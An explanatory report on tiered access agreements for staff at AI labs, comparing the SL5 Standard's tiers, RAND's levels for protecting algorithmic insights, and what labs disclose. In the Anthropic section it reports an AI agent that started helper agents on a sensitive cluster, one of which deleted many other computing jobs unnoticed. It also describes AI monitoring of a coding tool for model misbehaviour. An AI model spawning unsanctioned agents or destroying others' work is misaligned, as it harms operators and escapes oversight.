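# Tiered access agreements for staff who handle sensitive AI systems: foreign contact reporting, outside work, dual authorisation and limits after leaving

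## What is a tiered access agreement, and who would sign one?

A tiered access agreement is a contract that a person signs before getting access to sensitive systems or information. The more damage the person could do, the more duties it imposes. On the lowest tier, the signer promises secrecy and accepts some monitoring. On higher tiers, the signer may also have to report dealings with foreign nationals, ask before taking a second job, and accept limits that continue after they leave. Governments have long imposed duties like these on people who handle classified information. Applying them at the private companies that build advanced AI systems, known in the field as labs, is a much newer idea.

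The clearest published version for labs is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to withstand the most capable state spies. It sorts every position into one of five tiers, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of a lab's most valuable files. The acknowledgements list senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a caution that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement. The tiers are a proposal, and the listing is not evidence that anyone at either company has signed such an agreement.

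### What a lab has to protect

A trained AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called weights. Finding the right numbers takes vast amounts of data and computing power. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that time. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, but that costs far less than training it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The lab's usage restrictions and monitoring do not apply to a stolen copy.

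The weights of the largest models already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND judged that this size makes copying easier to notice or prevent. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read its weights in full, so a lab can have staff use the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Keeping weights on servers and off laptops is part of the second of RAND's five security levels. A lab that does this can draw up a fairly short list of the people and machines that could leak the weights.

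The other main asset, algorithmic insights, has no such list. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. These insights are very valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

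A stolen insight can't be run like a stolen model, but it can improve the models a thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model with people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned the method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. But a stolen training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, although they could still sell it.

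Insights are hard to protect because they can be very small. Participants in a 2025 RAND workshop said that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example is the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture behind most language models. Copies of an insight also accumulate in code, notes, slides and message threads. Researchers who return their laptops and badges when they leave a lab still remember what they learned there, and they may not even recognise which parts of it are proprietary.

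A signed promise, then, mostly backs up technical controls on weights, but protecting insights depends more on the promise itself, at least once the person has left. The workshop's panel of twenty experts judged that even an amateur adversary with a budget of $1,000 could feasibly get insights through former employees, though this judgement doesn't show how often former employees actually leak.

Unreleased models are a third thing to protect, because a person can misuse a model without having its weights. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, reported in April that a group of outsiders, including a third-party contractor for Anthropic, had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted. The group guessed where the model was by using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. By that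 account, the group had used the model continuously since its release, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. If the account is right, a contractor's access and some leaked knowledge were enough to reach the model.

### What makes someone an insider

Security specialists use the word "insider" more broadly than everyday speech, where it means a current employee. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" things such as an organisation's premises, information, equipment or networks. This includes people who have left and people who have knowledge but no login. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors, repair staff, and people who develop a product and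 know its secrets.

An insider threat is the risk that such a person does harm, on purpose or not. CISA separates carelessness, such as letting a stranger follow you through a secure door, from accidents, such as sending a document to a mistyped address. Deliberate harm includes theft, sabotage and leaks, and outsiders sometimes recruit the insider who does it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's revised guide for insider threat programmes, issued in September 2026, covers in more detail how hybrid and remote work alter an organisation's control over physical and digital access.

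A careless employee who has read and signed a clear access agreement may well follow it. A spy will sign it without intending to comply, so it helps against spies only indirectly. If a lab catches someone hiding a relationship that the agreement requires them to report, it can remove their access for that breach without having to prove that they stole something.

### Why duties follow access and not job title

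Two people with the title "research scientist" can pose very different risks. One may work only with small public models, while the other can start jobs on the machines that hold the lab's best model. A technician who replaces parts in those machines may also have a great deal of opportunity to do harm, despite a modest title. A rule that covered "senior staff" or "the security team" would leave out some people who can do a lot of harm and include some who can do little.

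The usual remedy is to grade each position by the harm its holder could cause. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a risk designation for every position. In the federal practice on which NIST draws, the designation reflects the damage the holder could do through misconduct. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rule to AI by basing the designation on the position's access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", those that the lab has designated as needing the highest protection. The lab reassesses each position every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly.

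Grading the agreements by access also spares staff with less access from intrusive questions, such as those about a foreign spouse or a side business. A lab has a much better reason to ask them of someone who can copy its model weights than of someone who books its travel.

The method works less well for insights, because people can learn them in conversation without being given access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this by dividing a lab's sensitive work into compartments, so that few people know all of it. Their stricter security levels add a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment and, higher up, a duty to report relationships. These measures keep what people know in line with their access only to the extent that researchers can do their jobs without talking across compartments, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

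### Contract, policy, agreement, clearance

An access agreement is easy to confuse with three other things that govern what staff may do. They differ broadly as follows, though the details vary by country and employer.

| | Who sets the terms | What it covers | Usual result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | Employer and employee | The job as a whole | Discipline, dismissal or a legal claim |
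| Company policy | The employer, which can often revise it alone | Everyone within the policy's scope | Discipline |
| Access agreement | The organisation that controls the system, with the person's signature | Particular systems or information | Loss of access, plus any sanction the agreement names |
| Security clearance | A government | Classified information | Loss of the clearance, and for some disclosures prosecution |

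A lab can end someone's access without ending their job, which is the practical difference between the first row and the third. Someone who declines a higher tier's terms can, in principle, keep working at a lower one.

NIST's catalogue of security controls covers access agreements under PS-6, where PS stands for "personnel security". US federal agencies must follow the catalogue for their own systems, while private companies can generally choose whether to use it unless a government contract requires it. Under the September 2020 revision of PS-6, an organisation writes its access agreements and reviews them at an interval it chooses. It verifies that each person signs before getting access, and signs again when the terms change or a period set by the organisation ends. A staff handbook can change without most people reading it, but anyone who refuses to sign new terms in an access agreement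 loses access.

NIST counts secrecy agreements, acceptable use agreements, rules of behaviour and conflict-of-interest agreements as access agreements. Signers acknowledge that they have read and understood the constraints and agree to abide by them. An electronic signature is normally enough. NIST's catalogue lets each organisation set how often agreements are reviewed and signed again. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft builds on the catalogue, choose a yearly review. They also ask for a new signature every year and whenever the person changes tier, the lab repeats its background checks, or the text of the agreement changes.

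NIST also lists three "enhancements" to PS-6, which are stricter additions to the basic control. It has withdrawn the first and moved its content to the control on screening. The second covers classified information that needs special protection. It requires a signed secrecy agreement and an authorisation demonstrated by the person's official government duties. A private lab cannot supply that authorisation by itself.

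Under the third enhancement, which matters most here, the organisation notifies people of "applicable, legally binding post-employment requirements" for protecting its information and has them sign an acknowledgement, where one applies, as part of getting initial access. These requirements must already be binding under some other source of law, because the enhancement creates no duties itself. NIST tells organisations to consult their lawyers on this point. If local law does not enforce a non-compete (a promise not to work for a competitor for a set time), an employee's signed acknowledgement does not make it enforceable.

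The lab has its best chance of getting a signature at the start, when the person wants access. Under a companion control, the organisation repeats the notice and collects another acknowledgement when the person leaves. But NIST concedes that an exit interview may not always be possible, because people fall ill or stop turning up. Someone who is leaving also has little to gain by signing.

A security clearance, unlike an access agreement, is a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. A lab cannot grant one, and model weights do not become classified just because they are valuable. Thiergart and colleagues use the word "clearance" for their top tier, but they mean a private company's own grade. They describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programmes. However, they say that vetting, which means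 checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access, is inherently limited when a private company does it. They leave open whether labs will need government help to do it well enough. An agreement cannot make up for these limits, because it records what a person promises, and the lab still needs some way to find out whether those promises can be trusted.

### Who would sign

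Researchers are the obvious signers, since they produce the insights and many of them work with the models directly. Infrastructure engineers should also sign because they run the machines that store and train those models. So should the security staff who manage keys and read logs, because they are well placed to misuse the keys and tamper with the logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add executives, whose knowledge of a lab's methods can be critical, and point out that engineers and IT staff often need to know a technique to apply it.

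Contractors and vendors are harder to cover with these agreements because a contractor's employee typically has an employment contract with the contractor, not the lab. NIST's answer is for organisations to write personnel security requirements into their purchasing documents, check that suppliers comply, and require notice when a supplier's employee with a badge or system privileges moves or leaves. Thiergart and colleagues go further and give outside developers' staff their own tier. If Anthropic's contractor in the Mythos case had signed such an agreement, it would have been clearer what the contractor owed Anthropic directly, though the agreement would not have blocked the login.

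Outside evaluators are another awkward case. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Most employees need much less access than that. But an evaluator is of little use to the public if it cannot publish its findings, so a lab cannot simply apply the secrecy terms it wrote for staff.

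### The four groups of duties

Beyond ordinary secrecy, the duties fall into four groups. Foreign contact reporting requires a person to tell the employer or a government about specified relationships or dealings with foreign nationals or organisations. Limits on outside work cover any job, consultancy, board seat, company or academic post that a person holds alongside the main job. Dual authorisation means two authorised people must approve an action, such as moving a model's weights, before it can happen. Post-employment restrictions are duties that continue or begin when a person leaves, such as secrecy or a ban on working for certain employers.

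Two questions apply to each term: does it reduce the risk, and can a private employer enforce it? The answers can differ. A ban on joining a competitor might keep know-how from a rival and still be unenforceable. A lab can build dual authorisation into its software, so it doesn't need a court to enforce that clause. For foreign contact reporting, the lab can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rule, but only if it finds out.

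## Which duties does each tier add?

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) has five tiers, called Sensitivity Levels and numbered SenL-1 to SenL-5. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it, so someone at SenL-4 also owes everything that SenL-3 requires. A person at SenL-1 would sign little that an ordinary technology company doesn't already ask for, while a person at SenL-5 would accept all four groups of duties: foreign contact reporting, restrictions on outside work, dual authorisation and limits after leaving.

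| Tier | Access, as far as the standard describes it | What the agreement adds | Repeat background check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Standard secrecy agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | No description | Nothing beyond SenL-1 | Interval not given |
| SenL-3 | No description | Foreign contact reporting; limits on outside work | Interval not given |
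| SenL-4 | No description, except that holders need an escort in the most secure areas | Acknowledgement of dual authorisation; travel notification | Interval not given |
| SenL-5 | Custody of the weights of covered models; entry to the most secure areas without an escort | Protocols specific to custodians; post-employment restrictions | Every 13 months |

SenL-3 is the first tier with duties that extend outside the office, covering the signer's foreign contacts and any other work they do.

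The acknowledgement at SenL-4 is a lighter duty than it sounds, because software or split cryptographic keys enforce dual authorisation whether or not anyone has signed. The signature mainly proves that the person knew the rule, which would matter if they tried to get round it. Travel notification also looks mild, since staff only have to tell the lab about a trip and nothing in the published text lets the lab refuse it.

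The post-employment restrictions at SenL-5 are harder to interpret. Secrecy agreements normally outlast the job at every tier, so the restrictions for custodians presumably go further, but Thiergart and colleagues don't indicate how far. Limiting these restrictions to the top tier is also odd. A researcher at SenL-3 could leave with a valuable training recipe in memory and be bound only by ordinary secrecy, while a custodian who knows far less about how the lab trains its models would leave under its strictest terms.

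### How a person qualifies for a tier

The lab grades the position first and then checks the person who will fill it. People at every tier complete what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that the US government uses to decide on security clearances. The government's SF-86 covers topics such as relatives, foreign contacts, past addresses and money. For the private version, the lab can draw only on sources that a private company may lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the lab also interviews the person and their referees about the person's character and reliability.

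This weakens the argument that tiers spare junior staff from intrusive questions. If the private form is even roughly as thorough as the original, a payroll clerk would have to disclose a foreign spouse when hired. The clerk would avoid only the continuing duty to report new contacts.

The custodian could do much more damage than the clerk, but would go through only one more repeat check over five years, four instead of three. Monitoring between the checks differs much more. For the two lowest tiers, the lab periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts, while for custodians it intensively monitors what they do on compartmented systems. If the monitoring turns up a warning sign, the lab can screen the person again early or suspend their access.

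Each repeat check requires a new signature on top of the yearly one. Under a literal reading, a custodian would sign in month 12 for the yearly signature and again in month 13 for the check, so it would be sensible for a lab to merge the two.

### Three employees at an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Harrow adopts the standard as drafted. Colin runs payroll and has ordinary corporate access, so his position is at SenL-1. Ewa researches training methods. The standard doesn't define the middle tiers, so Harrow has to use its own judgement and puts her position at SenL-3. Ruth is a custodian at SenL-5 who looks after the machines that hold the weights of Harrow's best model.

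All three fill in the disclosure form before they get access. Colin then only has to sign a secrecy agreement and acknowledge that Harrow monitors its systems.

Ewa signs the same terms and two more, which require her to report foreign contacts and limit her outside work. She discusses research with a former classmate at a foreign university, and she must report the classmate if the friendship falls within Harrow's definition of a foreign contact. She also advises a start-up on Fridays, and Harrow may tell her to change or drop that work.

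Ruth signs the same terms as Ewa, plus those for SenL-4 and SenL-5. She can enter the most secure server rooms without an escort, but she can't be in them alone, because the standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times. She also needs a second person's approval to copy the weights.

A year later, Ewa gets a job that gives her more direct access to the covered model, and Harrow grades the new position at SenL-4. The move triggers a new background check, this time with interviews. She signs a new agreement that keeps the reporting and outside-work terms. In it, she also acknowledges dual authorisation and agrees to notify Harrow of her travel. If Harrow wants her to start before the check is finished, it can give her provisional access with extra safeguards. Even at SenL-4, she can enter the secure server rooms only when accompanied by a custodian such as Ruth, and Harrow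 logs what she does there.

Colin's promotion to head of finance that spring does not change his agreement, as long as his access to models and infrastructure stays the same. He has fewer duties under his agreement than Ewa has under hers, even though he now outranks her.

Ewa could also refuse the new terms. She would still meet the conditions of her old position, but the standard does not oblige Harrow to keep it open for her.

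Moving to a lower tier is less straightforward. Suppose Ruth leaves the server rooms for a desk job at SenL-2. She signs a new agreement because her tier has changed, and the SenL-2 text contains no post-employment restrictions. But she still remembers how Harrow guards its weights, so Harrow will want the old restrictions to keep applying. The published standard doesn't settle whether they do. Harrow would be wise to settle it in the custodian's agreement before Ruth first signs, so that she can take it into account when deciding whether to accept the job.

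### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues leave most of the detail to a separate document, the SenL Framework, which they date to November 2025. That detail includes the full definitions of the tiers, the vetting procedures, the criteria for passing, and the complete terms of each tier's agreement. They cite a page for it on their task force's website, but it is unclear whether the full document is public.

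A lab using the standard would have to write much of the agreement itself. The standard doesn't define a foreign contact or set a deadline for reporting one. It doesn't specify whether staff need permission for outside work or whether the lab may forbid some kinds outright. It also doesn't say how long restrictions last after someone leaves or which employers are off limits, and it doesn't mention pay during the restricted period. The burden of each duty depends on these details. For example, most researchers would have little to report if the rule covered only close and continuing ties to foreign officials, but they would have to fill in a form after each conference if it covered every foreign colleague.

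Thiergart and colleagues also list unsolved problems. One is how to screen non-US citizens and staff at offices abroad to an equivalent standard. Another is whether labs can carry out the planned monitoring in states with strict rules, such as California's privacy and background-check laws and Illinois's law on biometric data. California's laws are especially relevant because Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters there.

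The standard still seems to be in its first version. In a development copy of *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) number it 0.1, with an update dated June 4, 2026, and expect significant refinement. The same copy includes a revised text on background checks, *Personnel Screening*, in which the SL5 Task Force offers labs two paths: a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who passes, or the SenL tiers, which a lab can run without the government. This text could change before release, so it indicates where the work is heading but isn't a settled rule. The government path has some official backing. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of partnership with AI companies.

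The missing detail also affects timing. The SL5 Task Force aims to let US labs activate this level of security within three to six months of choosing to (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). A lab could collect signatures in a few days. Interviewing everyone at the top two tiers and following up on what they disclose would take much longer, and the lab can't start until it has decided what would disqualify someone.

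The group behind the standard is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to *Guy*, a profile of someone who helped write it, published by the research training programme MATS. A mock data centre tests buildings and machines, so this work is not evidence that any lab has tried the agreements on its staff.

### RAND's levels for protecting insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND study used above to describe insights, covers the asset that the SL5 ladder handles least well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection, each matched to an attacker with a given number of people, amount of time and budget for a single operation.

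| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main duties and limits for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | A secrecy agreement that explicitly covers insights |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security training; a ban on sending sensitive insights over insecure channels; a formal exit process |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | A separate secrecy agreement for each compartment; screening of new hires in relevant roles; spot checks; no personal devices for research |
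| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state resources | Relationship reporting; approval for travel; review of publications; mandatory holidays; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | A thousand experts with years, up to $1 billion and state resources | Cleared personnel or an equivalent check; tighter travel restrictions; no remote work; possibly living on site |

Some of these duties resemble those in the SL5 Standard, but the wording differs. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose "all relationships that could present conflicts or coercion risks". That would include a partner who works for a rival lab, whom a foreign contact rule would miss if the partner is a fellow citizen. For insights this seems the better rule, because a domestic competitor can use a training recipe as well as a foreign state can. It is also vaguer, because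 an employee can tell fairly easily whether a friend is a foreign national but has to guess whether the friendship presents a coercion risk.

Travel rules are also stricter. SenL-4 staff notify the lab of their travel, while RAND's level 4 requires advance approval, especially for high-risk destinations. At level 5, a lab may forbid some trips for certain roles.

Level 4 adds a review of papers, blog posts and social media that might touch on sensitive insights, a duty with no counterpart in the SL5 Standard's short list. For researchers who build their careers on published work, this could well be a greater burden than anything in that list. Conversely, the personnel measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to protect insights neither limit outside work nor ban joining a competitor. Their main provision for people who leave is at level 2, where the exit process includes a reminder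 of continuing secrecy duties.

At level 5, only people within a single country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, would have access to certain insights, and they would not routinely share them with foreign colleagues. Staff in the most sensitive compartments would work in only one compartment and might have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving to another. They might also have to live at or next to the facility, which would limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. A private lab could adopt many of the rules at levels 3 and 4 on its own, but it can't issue the clearances that level 5 requires.

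### Grading people and grading protection

SenL-3 does not correspond to RAND's level 3, although both schemes have five levels. A SenL is a grade for one position, and a lab that follows the SL5 Standard has people at all five grades at once. RAND's levels grade the protection around an insight. A lab picks a level according to the attacker it wants to stop, and the duties at that level apply to the people with access to the insight, whatever their job.

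A lab can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Their framework is meant to help a lab work out what it would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and they don't recommend a level.

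Harrow's staff would have different duties under the two schemes. If Harrow protected its best training recipe at RAND's level 4, Ewa would need approval for travel even in her original job at SenL-3, because she knows the recipe. Ruth, who guards the weights, has the heaviest duties at Harrow under the SL5 Standard, but she would have none relating to the recipe because she has never learned it. Harrow could sensibly use the SenL tiers for access to machines and compartment agreements for what people know. Ewa would then sign two documents, and Harrow would have to make sure they don't contradict each other on matters such as travel.

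### How far to trust the levels

The RAND levels are based on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. Before the workshop, participants rated how feasible each method of attack was and how well security measures would counter it. The researchers turned the ratings into "gap scores", which compare the perceived strength of attackers with that of defences, and used them to adjust levels that looked too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature, and asked for comments on a draft from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

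This is a reasonable way to build a first framework for a problem with little public data, but it can't show that a level 4 lab would keep out a level 4 attacker. It provides even less evidence about any single duty, because each level is a bundle whose measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't rank. The study therefore can't help a lab that can afford only half of level 4 decide whether to start with relationship reporting or mandatory holidays.

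The participants largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, and on the importance of insider threats and personnel security. They disagreed about measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have these drawbacks. They disputed whether the protection was worth the drawbacks for a particular organisation, which depends on how valuable its insights are.

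A scenario in the study illustrates the extra work each level adds. A researcher on a lab's data team wants to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the mix of training data. With no compartments, she messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the owner of the recipe's compartment has to authorise the exchange, someone inside the compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind. At level 4, two people have to give approval, and her copy carries a traceable mark.

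By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass her request to two researchers in a separate secure building. A security officer reviews the researchers' summary, which then reaches her on removable media at an agreed handover point. At least four other people have worked on a question that once took a single message. If her next question depends on the answer, she has to repeat the whole process.

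The scenario includes no estimate of how much a lab's research would slow down, and the panel wasn't well placed to supply one. Its listed expertise is mostly in security engineering, security leadership, hardware and human intelligence, and it includes one AI researcher. Researchers would bear most of the delay, so a lab considering level 4 or 5 would do well to try the rules on one team first and measure how many fewer questions people ask.

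## What do AI companies require of their staff today?

Dual authorisation has the firmest public evidence of the four groups of duties, because Anthropic lists it among its current security controls. Much less is known about foreign contact reporting, outside work and limits after leaving. One reason is that labs write their safety frameworks to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, so the frameworks mostly cover models and machines. The terms employees sign normally stay in private personnel files. A lab could therefore already require all four groups of duties without mentioning them in its framework.

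| Company | Best-documented measure | Does it vary with access? | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dual authorisation for access to weights | Yes | Firm: the company's own reports, partly redacted |
| OpenAI | Limits on who may know about sensitive work | Yes, by project | Second-hand press account |
| Meta | Tighter access to the weights of riskier models | It varies with the model's risk | Firm as a policy, weak on what staff must do |
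| Google DeepMind | Non-competes | Not established | Press reports |
| xAI | Secrecy after leaving | Not established | A lawsuit against one former engineer |
| Microsoft | A general policy on protecting weights | Not established | Weak on any duty of staff |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ten notable controls that protect model weights, one of which requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights or other sensitive resources. The company had already listed two-party authorisation in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The idea, as an older Anthropic post explains, is that nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker to grant it for a limited period and gives a business reason.

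This duty varies with access, since only employees who need the weights have to request access to them. The published description covers only the request and does not specify whether a second person must also approve what the employee does with that access.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop "unsophisticated insiders" and most attackers who don't work for a state, but it doesn't claim they would stop every insider. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. At the invented lab Harrow, Ruth the custodian would count as sophisticated, and Ewa probably would too after her promotion.

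The approval rule therefore applies largely to people whom Anthropic excludes from its security claim. The rule still makes theft harder, because a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague. But the SL5 Standard reserves its heaviest duties for these same people, so an access agreement would add the most for them.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, Anthropic again listed two-party approval and again excluded sophisticated insiders. It also stated that no leading developer meets the higher standard. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

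Anthropic also monitors its staff. The security team watches servers and staff devices for outside attackers and malicious insiders. A separate system checks how staff use Claude Code, the company's AI coding tool, mainly to catch misbehaviour by the model. In February, an AI supervisor reviewed at least 10% of the tool's code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

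Anthropic hasn't always monitored staff more closely as their access grows, which the SL5 Standard would require. A small minority of employees opted out of the Claude Code checks, some because they handled user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents, one of which deleted many other computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the helpers only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still misses some employees and some work on sensitive clusters.

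Anthropic plans to close such gaps. In the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027. AI would search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". The roadmap is open to revision, so this is a goal and not yet a condition of employment. If Anthropic achieves it, its researchers will work under much closer observation than most office workers, even if they sign no new agreements.

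Anthropic has also tried stricter working conditions on a small scale. According to *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and altered targets, the company had built prototype environments under extreme security by October 2026, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It didn't focus on physical security, so the trial offers little evidence of how staff would cope with rules such as requiring escorts or two people in a room, although it may show how much isolated networks slow them down.

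Controls are weakest for contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology. Only the vendors had vetted these people. The August commentary also describes what appears to be the Mythos Preview case from April. In its account, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the company found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

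None of Anthropic's ten controls covers foreign contacts, outside work or limits after leaving. The controls are technical measures, so they would be unlikely to include such terms.

### OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025, after it said that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Wilkins relays the details from the Financial Times in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. The company reduced the number of employees with access to sensitive information, such as new algorithms, and limited where they could discuss it, a practice it calls "information tenting". It also installed fingerprint scanners at its offices and blocked its computers from connecting to the internet without approval.

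Tenting resembles the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for algorithmic insights, in that access depends on the project. It also restricts conversation, which approval rules for weights don't. Wilkins doesn't report whether people sign a separate agreement when they join a tented project, so the account is evidence that rules vary with access, but not that companies impose any of the four groups of duties.

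He suggests a second possible motive. Meta was then recruiting OpenAI's researchers, reportedly with signing bonuses of up to nine figures. Tenting would reduce what a typical recruit could take to Meta, but not what the people inside the tent could take, and Meta would presumably most like to hire them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that quotes this clause, describes the details of those safeguards as vague or missing. An OpenAI researcher reading the clause would learn that the rules may become stricter, but not what new restrictions they would have to accept.

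### Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, sorts models by risk. For models in the "high" category, Meta promises heightened access controls on the weights. For models in the more dangerous "critical" category, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk oversees those controls. The framework qualifies the controls only for this category, where they apply "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

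Meta also argues that, in the critical category, strict limits on access to the weights are "functionally incompatible" with continued development, because a broader team has to work with the model. If so, a lab with tiered access can keep its list of custodians short only once a model is finished. RAND's suggestion that staff use a model through an interface partly addresses this, but an interface that works for testing a model may not work for changing how it learns.

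Meta's framework contains no rule on foreign contacts, outside work or what staff may do after leaving. It doesn't describe who gets access to the weights or what they sign.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including the other three, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and lists weight security as a common component. It doesn't establish how a company authorises someone to use the weights, or what that person promises in return. DeepMind's non-competes and xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer are more specific, but they concern people who leave, and neither shows that staff with more access have more duties.

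### What has changed since 2024

Two years ago, outsiders described much looser habits. In June 2024, the Washington Times reported on an investigation that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, carried out in coordination with the State Department (Washington Times, 2024). Gladstone's team met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and heard of staff working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks and running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. A security official at one lab was reportedly not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, but Gladstone's founders pointed out that a competent thief would hide what they had stolen.

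These findings are hard to check because Gladstone withheld the labs' names to protect its sources. Readers can't tell whether the stories came from one careless company or several. The State Department stressed that the assessment didn't explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper.

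The laptop in the café would now be less of a danger, at least at Anthropic. According to its February report, only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, and staff devices run only approved software. The systems also reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. OpenAI's tenting and internet restrictions address similar habits.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts leading labs at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels for model weights. A system at that level can probably stop criminal syndicates or insider threats. The estimate looks generous for insiders, because Anthropic, the lab that has published the most detail, explicitly doesn't claim to stop people who can reach the systems that process its weights. A signed agreement probably wouldn't have prevented the lapses at Anthropic that the essay lists from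 March 2026, when a misconfigured system revealed information about Mythos Preview early and the company accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code.

Most of the documented changes since 2024 therefore concern machines, buildings and the flow of information. Labs may have tightened their contracts too, but there is much less evidence of that.

### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out baseline security practices, drawing on member companies' publications and discussions with their security experts. It recommends that each company run a programme to detect insider threats. The company would give people only the access their work needs, keep accurate records of that access, label sensitive data and monitor for unusual behaviour. Security-critical tasks would require at least two administrators. Staff would also get training on insider threats, partly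 so that they hold each other to account.

Of the four groups, only dual authorisation appears in this list. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum recommends clear acceptable use policies for third parties who test a company's models. These policies are the brief's closest equivalent to an access agreement, but they don't cover staff. The Forum calls its recommendations a starting point that may not suit every firm, and their publication doesn't prove that any particular member follows them.

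Anthropic's advice to the industry goes further than the Forum's. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, Anthropic recommends that labs protect themselves against insiders at every level, including the chief executive. To meet that standard, a tiered agreement would have to bind senior managers and be enforceable by someone other than the chief executive.

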